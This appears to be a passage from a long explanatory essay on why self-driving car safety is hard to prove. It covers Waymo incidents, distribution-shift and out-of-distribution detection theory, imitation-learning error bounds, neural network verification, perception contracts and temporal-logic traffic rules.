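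On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports Waymo's reply that the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo has since recalled about 4,500 cars. No cause for the autumn entries is public. Infobae suggests that detailed maps are hard to reconcile with sudden changes to a road, which is plausible but has not been confirmed as the cause for these cars.

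### What a change of conditions does to an error rate

The standard theory of distribution shift comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let S be the source distribution, the conditions that supplied the labelled data, and T the target distribution, the conditions the car will meet. For a network h that gives yes-or-no answers, and that belongs to a class of networks H,

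error on T ≤ error on S + ½d(S, T) + λ

The error on S is what an ordinary held-out test measures.

The term ½d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of conditions are for networks in H. Any two of these networks disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and ½d(S, T) is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs. Estimating it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether two networks give the same answer.

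The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single network in H can reach. The proof compares h with the network that reaches this minimum, h*. On the target, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two networks disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on the source, where it is at most the sum of the two networks' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

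Suppose, using invented figures, that a network errs on 0.1 percent of scenes in Phoenix, that ½d between Phoenix and a snowy Denver is 4 percent, and that λ is 0.1 percent. The bound on the error in Denver is then 4.2 percent, which would be useful for research but not for certification. A guaranteed error rate of 1 in 10 million would require every term to be below 1 in 10 million. Showing that ½d is that small raises the same problem as measuring how far a simulator is from the road.

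The greater difficulty is λ. Suppose that one image in five, in both old and new conditions, shows a gap in a line of cones. In the training data, traffic was always meant to go through the gap. In the new conditions, the gap always leads into a closed lane where people are working. If the old and new images cannot be told apart, ½d is zero, yet a network that was perfect on the old images errs on 20 percent of the new ones. Any single network must treat the gap the same way in both conditions, so λ is also 20 percent.

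No number of unlabelled images would reveal this, because the same images could come from a place where every gap is open and the error is zero. The two possibilities differ only in their labels, so somebody has to find out what the gaps mean in the new conditions. A developer can assume that λ is small, which is often reasonable for a change of camera or daylight but least safe when the rules of the road have changed.

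### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car can't label its surroundings as it drives, but it can try to recognise inputs unlike its training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. Most methods calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. If the highest probability that the network gives to any class is low, the input may be unfamiliar. But a network can also give a high probability to a class when the input is unlike anything in its training data. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues instead compared the values in the network's hidden layers with those for the training images, and flagged inputs that were far from all known classes. Another approach trains several networks separately and raises an alarm when their outputs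 differ, which works unless they all make the same mistake. Developers can also train a network to reject odd images, but the odd things a car meets on the road may differ from those in training.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked when such a detector can be learned. The learner trains only on familiar examples. It is then given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and must classify the familiar correctly and reject the rest. The problem counts as learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best detector in the set it chooses from, whatever the unfamiliar examples are within a stated range.

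Researchers have proved that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn to recognise unfamiliar situations from familiar examples alone, unless the range of possible situations is restricted. One obstacle is that the same image can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar situation. The best decision then depends on how common each is, and familiar examples contain no information about that. Even without this overlap, learning fails for many detectors of limited complexity when the number of possible inputs is infinite, because some unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

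They also proved that a sufficiently flexible detector can learn the task if the possible inputs are finite in number and the two kinds don't overlap. Digital images are finite in number, but a two-megapixel colour image can take about 256 to the power of six million values, so the result doesn't show that a practical amount of training data would be enough. Detectors can still be useful, but the theorems mean that a guarantee has to assume something about what the unfamiliar situations will look like, and the developers don't know that.

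Networks have become much better at detecting unfamiliar objects in driving images. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a network can mark objects outside its known classes, such as animals on the road. By 2024, leading methods found 95 percent of the unfamiliar pixels while wrongly flagging less than 5 percent of the ordinary ones, and less than 1 percent on a companion set of road obstacles. But the main test has only about 100 photographs, so even if a method found the unfamiliar object in all of them, its true miss rate could still be 3 percent.

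Unfamiliar objects are only part of the problem. Some, such as a man in a dinosaur costume, are easy to avoid, and Waymo's cars have illegally passed school buses, which are a familiar sight. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car was doing 17 miles an hour, and the girl reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

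None of those things is unusual on its own, so a detector of unfamiliar pixels would not be expected to respond to such a scene. With the delay and braking assumed in the van example, a car at that speed needs about 6.4 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time if a child appeared closer than that. Education Week (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining how the car is designed to behave in school zones at pick-up and drop-off times.

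### How many alarms are false

Unfamiliar situations are rare, so most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Let ρ be the share of miles with a situation the car can't handle, c the chance that the detector catches it, and f the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary mile. The share of alarms that are genuine is

cρ / (cρ + f(1 − ρ))

Suppose a fleet meets a situation it was not prepared for once every 10,000 miles (ρ), recognises 99 percent of these situations (c) and raises a false alarm once every 1,000 miles (f). These figures are invented. In 15 million miles, which Waymo drives in about a month, the fleet would meet 1,500 such situations and fail to recognise 15. It would also raise about 15,000 false alarms, or 500 a day, so only 9 percent of its alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 miles.

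That is a very strict requirement for a detector that checks every image. At 25 miles an hour and ten images a second, a car takes 1,440 images per mile. If false alarms are independent, a limit of one per 1,000 miles allows one in about 1.4 million images. Errors usually come in clusters, which makes the limit somewhat easier to meet, but the benchmark results are still far from meeting it. If a detector wrongly flagged a few percent of pixels, nearly every image would contain a false mark unless later processing removed it.

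Engineers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector then misses more real problems. The right setting depends on what the car does after an alarm. When 9 percent of alarms are genuine, stopping every time reduces total harm only if ignoring a genuine alarm does at least about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. That is probably true on a quiet street, but it may not be on a freeway, where an unnecessary stop can kill someone.

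### Errors that the car brings on itself

A car's own mistakes can also take it into unfamiliar conditions, because a model that imitates human drivers does worse once it departs from what they would have done.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on this damage in 2010. Suppose the model chooses a different action from the human with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the human's driving produces. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step spent outside the lane. Over T steps,

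cost of the model ≤ cost of the human + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the first error being possible at any of the T steps, and the other from that error spoiling up to T steps, because the model may never return to situations covered by its training.

At ten steps a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 extra bad steps, or 36 seconds out of the lane. If every error stayed isolated, the car would average only 0.6 bad steps. The bound describes the worst case, and real cars usually correct small deviations. But to guarantee fewer than one bad step in 1,000 such minutes, the error rate must be below 3 in a billion. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the bound.

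In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a model on human driving.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask a human what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these examples to the earlier data, train a new model and repeat.

The training data then include the model's own mistakes along with ways to recover from them. After enough rounds, the bound becomes roughly

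cost of the model ≤ cost of the human + uTε

plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate on the collected situations, including those that the models' own driving produced. The factor u is the total extra cost of one wrong action if the human takes over straight afterwards. If a human can bring the car back into its lane within a second, u is at most 10 steps. The main term is then 10 × 600 × 0.001 = 6 bad steps, compared with 360 before.

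The improvement depends on being able to recover from errors. After an error that nobody could correct, such as entering a closed lane between barriers, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. DAgger also requires letting an unfinished model drive badly, in a simulator or with a person ready to intervene. It relies on people to say how they would have steered a car they weren't driving, which they find hard. The procedure covers only situations that the models reached, so the data still contain few examples of rare hazards.

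### Stopping, asking for help and staying away

Once the car recognises that it is in difficulty, it needs a safe response, which is usually to stop. On a quiet street, stopping gives the car and its remote staff time, and the cars behind can go around it. On a freeway, a stopped car is itself a hazard, because a driver approaching from behind at 65 miles an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 100 metres to stop.

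Stopping can also be dangerous at low speed. The Atlanta cars stopped in the floodwater, and the Cruise car in 2023 should have stayed where it was instead of pulling over. The Dallas Observer reports that a March 2026 video from Austin showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that at least 63 had to be retrieved by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its article misreports the question in the Austin bus case, so these figures need a better source. Still, a stop that is safe for one car can be unsafe for a fleet during an outage, because every car meets the same dark traffic lights and stops at once.

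Remote assistance can resolve many of these stops, but the people providing it make mistakes. Using invented rates, if one in ten of Waymo's half a million weekly trips led to a question, and staff answered 1 in 1,000 questions wrongly, there would be about 50 wrong answers a week. Most would be harmless, but the Austin answer sent a car past a loading school bus. For such questions, the software could require a second opinion before moving, or refuse to proceed while its cameras show flashing lights. This adds delay, which is acceptable when the car is already stopped for a school bus.

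A car at freeway speed usually has no time to request help. At 65 miles an hour it covers 290 metres in ten seconds, so it may be deep inside a work zone before anybody answers. An outage or a storm can also produce many requests at once, when each takes longest to resolve.

In principle, the safest fallback is to keep the car away from conditions it can't handle. This works well when the condition is known in advance and changes slowly, such as forecast snow or a closure that the highway agency has entered in a reliable database. It can fail otherwise. Waymo's April flood limits didn't keep its cars out of the water in May, and according to the dates Infobae gives, its cars entered closed lanes three days after the new limits in November. Conditions can also change during a trip, and a car that meets an unexpected storm still has to drive out of it or find somewhere safe to stop.

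Barring self-driving cars from freeways removes some risk but shifts some to other roads, because some trips continue there. On the mileage and crash shares given earlier, human drivers have about 2.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile off the interstates as on them. That average includes fast rural roads, so it is a poor guide to Waymo's risk on city streets, where its injury record is good. California's ban is still easy to justify, because the danger to road workers was specific and had recurred after a fix.

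Each of these fallbacks works only if the alarm comes before the car enters the water or passes the first cone. Engineers do not yet have a monitor that detects when the car is about to face a situation it can't handle, early enough to act safely, with a proven limit on how often it fails to do so and few enough false alarms for the service to run. Present detectors measure how unusual an input looks, but not whether this particular car can handle the next ten seconds. Predicting that requires a model of what the car will do and how other road users will respond.

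### Showing that a repair works

After a failure, engineers can usually make the software handle the recorded event correctly. A regulator needs to know that the repair covers every situation of the same kind and that the new version doesn't perform worse in other situations.

The first difficulty is defining the kind of failure. The school-bus remedy of November 2025 stopped the car from prioritising getting out of the way over staying put, which defines the failures by their cause. A child or a police officer cares about the outcome, a car passing a bus with its stop arm out. The Austin car did this in January because remote staff gave it a wrong answer, so a complete repair for one cause can leave the danger in place.

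Testing can support part of the claim. It takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure to show that a repaired car illegally passes a stopped bus less than once in 10,000 encounters. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Education Week. At 3,000 a week, the fleet would need ten weeks. This is practical if somebody checks every encounter instead of counting citations. However, the fleet can collect this evidence only after the software is on the road, and the evidence covers only the kinds of encounter that happened in those weeks.

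Showing that nothing else has become worse is harder, because the check has to cover most of driving. When engineers retrain a network on failures, they change weights that also affect its behaviour in other situations. In the August 2025 release, for example, a change to prediction caused a fault in yielding to buses.

A recent method tries to prevent such side effects by construction. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original driving policy π untouched and add a correction:

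new action = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

Here s is the state, δ is a learned correction and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The method first searches for the feasible set, the states from which the original policy would never crash. It starts with all states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which the policy leads to an unsafe one. It then searches for the recoverable states, which lie outside the feasible set but from which some sequence of corrections leads safely back to it. The gate opens only in recoverable states and closes once the car is back in the feasible set, so everywhere else the new policy acts exactly like the original.

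In 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, the method reduced safety incidents by 48 percent and largely preserved the original driving performance. This is a useful result, and measuring competence by which situations the policy can handle safely is better than measuring how odd an image looks. But the guarantee assumes that the next state follows exactly from the present state and action, which isn't true when other people are involved. It also requires exact knowledge of both sets, which Guan and Li estimate in practice with neural networks and chosen thresholds. If a network wrongly places a dangerous state in the feasible set, the gate stays closed and the original policy keeps driving and crashes.

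The method also repairs only the behaviour that its definition of "unsafe" covers. If "unsafe" means a collision, a car that passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone counts as safe and is not corrected. No one can yet prove that a repair removes a whole class of failures without adding new ones, and such a proof would first need a definition of that class precise enough for a computer to check.

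## Specifying and verifying what a neural network must do

Neural network verification is an attempt to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For a network N, a set of inputs X and a property P, the claim is

for every x in X, the output N(x) satisfies P

X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one level in each brightness value, and P might be "the network still reports a pedestrian". A single input in X that violates P is a counterexample and disproves the claim. Testing can find counterexamples but can rarely rule them out, because there are usually too many inputs to test. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants.

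### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks consist mostly of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network whose input x is the car's sideways distance from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

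y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation carries the range of the input through the network one step at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this bound does not prove the property.

Yet the property is true, because y is the car's distance from the centre and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on the same x. Both could equal 1 only if the car were a metre to the right and a metre to the left of the centre at once.

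Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is zero or less, h₁ is 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is at most 1 and the property holds.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Each split fixes a hidden unit as either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). Once every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function on the inputs that remain, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. But n units that are not yet fixed can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

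A clever search can skip most of the cases, but probably no method is fast on every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or not c".

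The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. For the condition above, it has the unit max(0, c − a − b), which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each input x contributes the term x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of these terms over all conditions and inputs. It is zero if the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. The property "the output is always positive" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

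A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, along with thousands of scheduling and routing problems that have no known fast general method. The theorem is about the worst case, though. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and four of the competing tools solved them all.

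### What current tools can verify

Katz's group also built Reluplex, an early verifier that extended a standard method for linear problems and split a hidden unit's behavior into cases only when necessary. The group tested it on ACAS Xu, a system of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished.

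Current tools replace intervals with sloping lines. If the input z of a hidden unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the small network, this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, without any splitting. In larger networks, the linear bounds can be too loose to prove the property, so the tool splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops a part once the bound proves the property there, and it stops if it finds a counterexample. Graphics processors speed this up by handling many parts at once.

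The tool α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the 2026 competition with this method. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Some of the winner's results were:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
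|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turning advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Objects in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
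| Photographs in 1,000 categories (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now take less than two minutes each. VGG-16 has about twice as many parameters as YOLOv8x, the detector that Taylor and colleagues tested in fog, so a large number of parameters does not by itself prevent a proof. The number of hidden units that the permitted changes leave undecided matters more. Some of the VGG-16 problems permit a change to only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the tool left more than a third of their problems, in which every value could change by one brightness level, unsettled. Recent driving models are also transformers but far larger. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, for example, has about 10 billion parameters.

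The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for driving. The networks recognised between 82 and 96 percent of German signs in ordinary tests, but no tool proved that any of the 45 answers would stay the same under small changes to the image. Results were better for a simplified version of the YOLO detector, where α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 problems that at least one box would still mark the right object, but the images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

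Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. It classified 84 percent of test images correctly, and for 66 percent its answer provably stayed correct when each pixel value changed by up to two levels. A similar network, trained for changes of up to eight levels, classified 57 percent correctly, and for 35 percent its answer provably stayed correct under changes of that size.

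Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but it made ten such errors on other problems. The creators of the transformer problems had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

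### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. It works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse their internal workings. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019.

Let σ be the typical size of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. If someone changes the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. After a change of size r, the winning answer's share is still at least

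Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The share stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 percent, R is about 1.16. The tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If about 690 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 99 percent. Repeating this for every image takes a lot of computing in a car that processes ten images a second.

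The certificate also covers very little of what happens on a road. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1.2 million values. Brightening every value by about a quarter of one level, out of 255, uses up the whole radius of 1.16, and so does turning a single black pixel white. Fog that brightened every value by 25 levels would produce a change about 90 times the radius. A van that hides half of a pedestrian, or a kind of vehicle the network has never seen, is not a small numerical change.

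Researchers have tried to verify networks against changes that are more physical, such as camera movement. In one set of competition problems, the camera moves on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 25 miles an hour covers in about a millionth of a second. The best tools proved that the network's answer stays the same in 93 of 100 cases.

Both kinds of certificate show only that an answer does not change. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original image, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss them in every similar image. To prove that the answer is right, an engineer has to specify the right answer.

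### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers can write down the input set X for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. A property can therefore start with "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower". A camera, however, delivers millions of brightness values. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, X would have to be the set of all images that contain one, and nobody has a formula for that set. It would have to include images of people in wheelchairs, people carrying ladders and an arm showing from behind a van, but exclude an image whose only person is on a poster.

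In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman says that engineers normally write requirements and then test the code against them, but with machine learning "you don't know how to write the requirements". He imagines developers who train a car to avoid people, using colleagues in orange safety shirts as examples. The network may learn to recognise the shirts, and the developers can't easily tell by looking inside it.

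Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry made a similar argument in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Fully specifying a network that detects road users would require a formal definition of each kind of road user, which they consider extremely difficult, if not impossible. They recommend starting from a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects, because engineers can state that precisely. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) adds that existing verification methods do not scale to systems with complex learned perception. Faster tools would help with scaling, but engineers would still need a formal definition of each kind of road user to specify the network fully.

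*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for such systems, and argues for statistical ones. It points out that a maximum error rate is fairly easy to specify for an object detector. But the people who label the test images then define what counts as a pedestrian, and the evidence can only be a statistical error bound.

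### Limited properties and generated images

Engineers can still verify the properties they can specify. If a planning network receives a list of objects with distances and speeds, they could try to prove that it always brakes fully when a pedestrian is in the lane less than 12 metres ahead. The inputs have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu, and there may be few enough of them for current tools to handle. But the proof covers only how the network responds to the object list, so it does not cover a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

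Another approach replaces the missing formula with a generative model, a second network that generates images from a few numbers. In the table's problems with generated images, this network takes a distance and four other numbers and generates the camera view of a car at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. Together they form a single network with five inputs, and the property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 cases and disproved it in 12.

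This gives the verifier a precise question about images, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. These measure at most 64 by 64 pixels, and only four numbers represent the light, the road, the weather and the type of car. Each problem also covers only a small range of those numbers. When the tool finds a counterexample, the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have shown the car at the wrong distance. The estimating network was trained alongside the generator, so the two may also share mistakes that no proof would reveal.

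A similar set of 60 problems concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Several tools settled all of them, proving 59. The generator in these problems needs to draw only one kind of scene, a taxiway with a line down the middle. A city street contains much more, so a proof about generated streets would depend mainly on the quality of the generator. This raises the same problem as the accuracy of a simulator.

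### Perception contracts

Mitra's group starts from the controller instead. It calculates how wrong the perception system can be before the car leaves a set of safe states, and makes that the requirement. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions, where R is a set of safe states that the car should never leave:

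- Conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment under consideration, the reading that perception produces lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, any reading in M(x) makes the controller choose an action that keeps the car in R.

If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it never leaves R, because every step that starts there also ends there. The correctness condition does not involve images, so engineers can prove it with ordinary methods.

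Suppose that a car must stay within half a metre of the lane centre. Its true offset is d, its perception reports y, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the reported offset. The new offset is d − y/2, which stays within half a metre exactly when

2d − 1 ≤ y ≤ 2d + 1

This interval is the contract M(d). When the car is in the centre, the reading can be wrong by a metre in either direction. When the car is half a metre to the right, any reading from 0 to 2 metres is acceptable, so perception only has to avoid placing the car on the left. The contract gives a precise requirement for the network without anyone having to define what a lane marking looks like.

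*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception (2021)* shows how to build such a contract for a lane-keeping system whose network estimates the car's offset and its angle to the lane. The method divides the possible states into regions. For each region, it uses recorded data to fit a linear function that predicts the network's reading from the true values, then calculates a radius around that prediction within which every reading keeps the car safe. Miao and colleagues report that program analysis proved the correctness condition for this system, so the car cannot leave its lane if the network's readings stay within these radii. But they only checked the readings on recorded data, because the network and its dependence on the environment were too complex for a proof.

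Mitra's group has since extended the idea to aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts (2023)* analyses a camera-based system for landing an aircraft, which involves considerably more complicated motion than lane keeping. It identifies states and environmental conditions in which the aircraft can touch down safely, and others, such as a low sun, that may make landing unsafe. By January 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had found in simulation that it improved alignment with the runway and was planning a test on an experimental aeroplane. A contract is easier to write for a runway than for a street because engineers know the runway's exact shape and position in advance. But they also have to make sure that the runway is free of obstacles, which is closer to detecting pedestrians.

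A contract cannot correct the car while it drives, because M(x) depends on the true state, which the car doesn't know. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For each reading, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were the real one. If perception places the car in front at 20 metres, but the true distance could be from 14 to 23, the controller brakes as if it were 14 metres.

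They tested this in a simulator, on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With two learned networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, or 73 percent, and the average trip took only 2.8 percent longer.

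This is a large improvement for a small addition to existing networks. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the estimated set always contains the true state. They trained a network on about 5,000 examples to estimate that set, but on new data the set contained the true state only 91.2 percent of the time. At that rate, a car taking ten readings a second would get nearly one a second that the theorem does not cover. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to such readings and expect any method that learns the set from data to have the same difficulty.

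The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. This is reasonable for braking behind another car but hard to satisfy for steering, because a sharp left turn that keeps a car at the right edge of its lane from leaving it can push a car at the left edge out.

Contracts therefore solve part of the specification problem. They give a network a precise requirement whenever engineers can describe the safe states and model the car's motion. Engineers can still only test statistically whether the network meets that requirement, and the result holds only for the environments that experts thought to include. In lane keeping, perception always produces a number that engineers can compare with the truth, but it produces no number for a pedestrian it misses.

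### Traffic rules in temporal logic

The law requires drivers to do much more than stay in a lane. Many traffic rules depend on the order of events. Engineers can write such rules in a formal language called temporal logic, and a computer can then check whether a recorded or simulated drive follows them.

In Texas, for example, a driver who meets a school bus that has stopped for students with its signals flashing must stop before reaching it. The driver must then wait until the bus moves off, the signals stop or the bus driver waves the car on. The rule has an exception for a bus on the other roadway of a divided highway. A simplified version of the rule is

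G((meet ∧ ¬separate) → (¬pass W released))

G means "at all times", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". W means "until", or "forever" if what follows it never happens. "Meet" is true at the moment the car comes upon the bus, and "released" becomes true when any of the three permitted events happens. "¬separate" expresses the exception. In words, whenever the car meets such a bus and the roadways are not separate, the car doesn't pass until one of those events happens.

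Small choices in the formula matter. If an engineer replaced "meet" with "the signals are flashing", the ban would start again a moment after the bus driver waved the car on, and a car that obeyed the wave would break the rule.

Temporal logic makes the rule precise, but the formula also depends on perception, because the car or a remote agent still has to establish whether a school bus with flashing signals is ahead. In Austin in January, the remote agent told the car that the bus had no active signals. That answer makes "meet" false, so the car satisfies the formula while it drives past the children.

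Even so, such formulas are useful in testing. Fremont and colleagues describe an experiment with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a car. Researchers wrote the safety requirements in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. They ran more than 1,000 simulated tests of real driving software and found several dozen violations. When they repeated selected tests on a track with a real car and a robotic dummy, they got several unsafe runs and one collision. The formulas let a computer pick out the failures, but the tests proved nothing about situations nobody had simulated.

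Researchers have formalised only selected parts of any traffic code. In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich formalised a small group of German motorway rules, including the rule on keeping a safe distance. Their version gives a car that has just been cut off a few seconds to restore the gap. In 2022 they added rules for intersections. The German road traffic regulations have more than 50 sections, many with several rules each, so most of the code still exists only in ordinary language.

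Rules can also conflict. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to get around a double-parked van. Fremont and colleagues mention one proposal, a "rulebook" that ranks the requirements so that the planner breaks a minor one before a major one. Vague rules are harder to formalize. The German regulations begin by requiring constant caution and mutual consideration from everyone on the road, but how much caution is enough depends on what other road users are about to do.

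## Planning among people whose behaviour is uncertain

How cautious a self-driving car has to be depends on which actions by other people its planner allows for. The planner can allow for everything they could physically do, assume they will behave reasonably, or estimate the probability of each possible action. The choice matters a great deal in an unprotected left turn, where the car has no green arrow and must yield to oncoming traffic.

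Suppose a car is waiting to turn left and needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. The next oncoming car is 70 metres from the crossing point and travelling at the speed limit of 14 metres a second (about 31 miles an hour). If it holds that speed, it arrives after 5 seconds, one second after the turning car has cleared the lane.

A worst-case planner must allow for the driver accelerating. At 3 metres per second squared, the oncoming car would arrive after 3.6 seconds and hit the turning car. The planner therefore waits until no car at that speed is within 80 metres, which can take a very long time on a busy street.

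A planner that assumes reasonable behaviour allows the oncoming driver one second to react. It assumes that the driver may accelerate during that second, but will then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder if necessary. The oncoming car would then stop within 52 metres. The planner makes the turn because, even if its own car stalled in the lane, the other driver could stop with 18 metres to spare. However, a driver who is looking at a phone may not react within a second, and the planner's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

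A probabilistic planner estimates how often that happens. If 1 driver in 1,000 speeds up at the wrong moment, and 1 in 100 of those then fails to brake, the car has one collision in 100,000 turns. A company that makes half a million such turns a week would have five collisions a week. If only 1 in 1,000 of the accelerating drivers failed to brake, the company would have one collision every two weeks. So whether the turn is acceptable depends on a rate so low that measuring it requires watching a huge number of turns.

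### A rule for following distance

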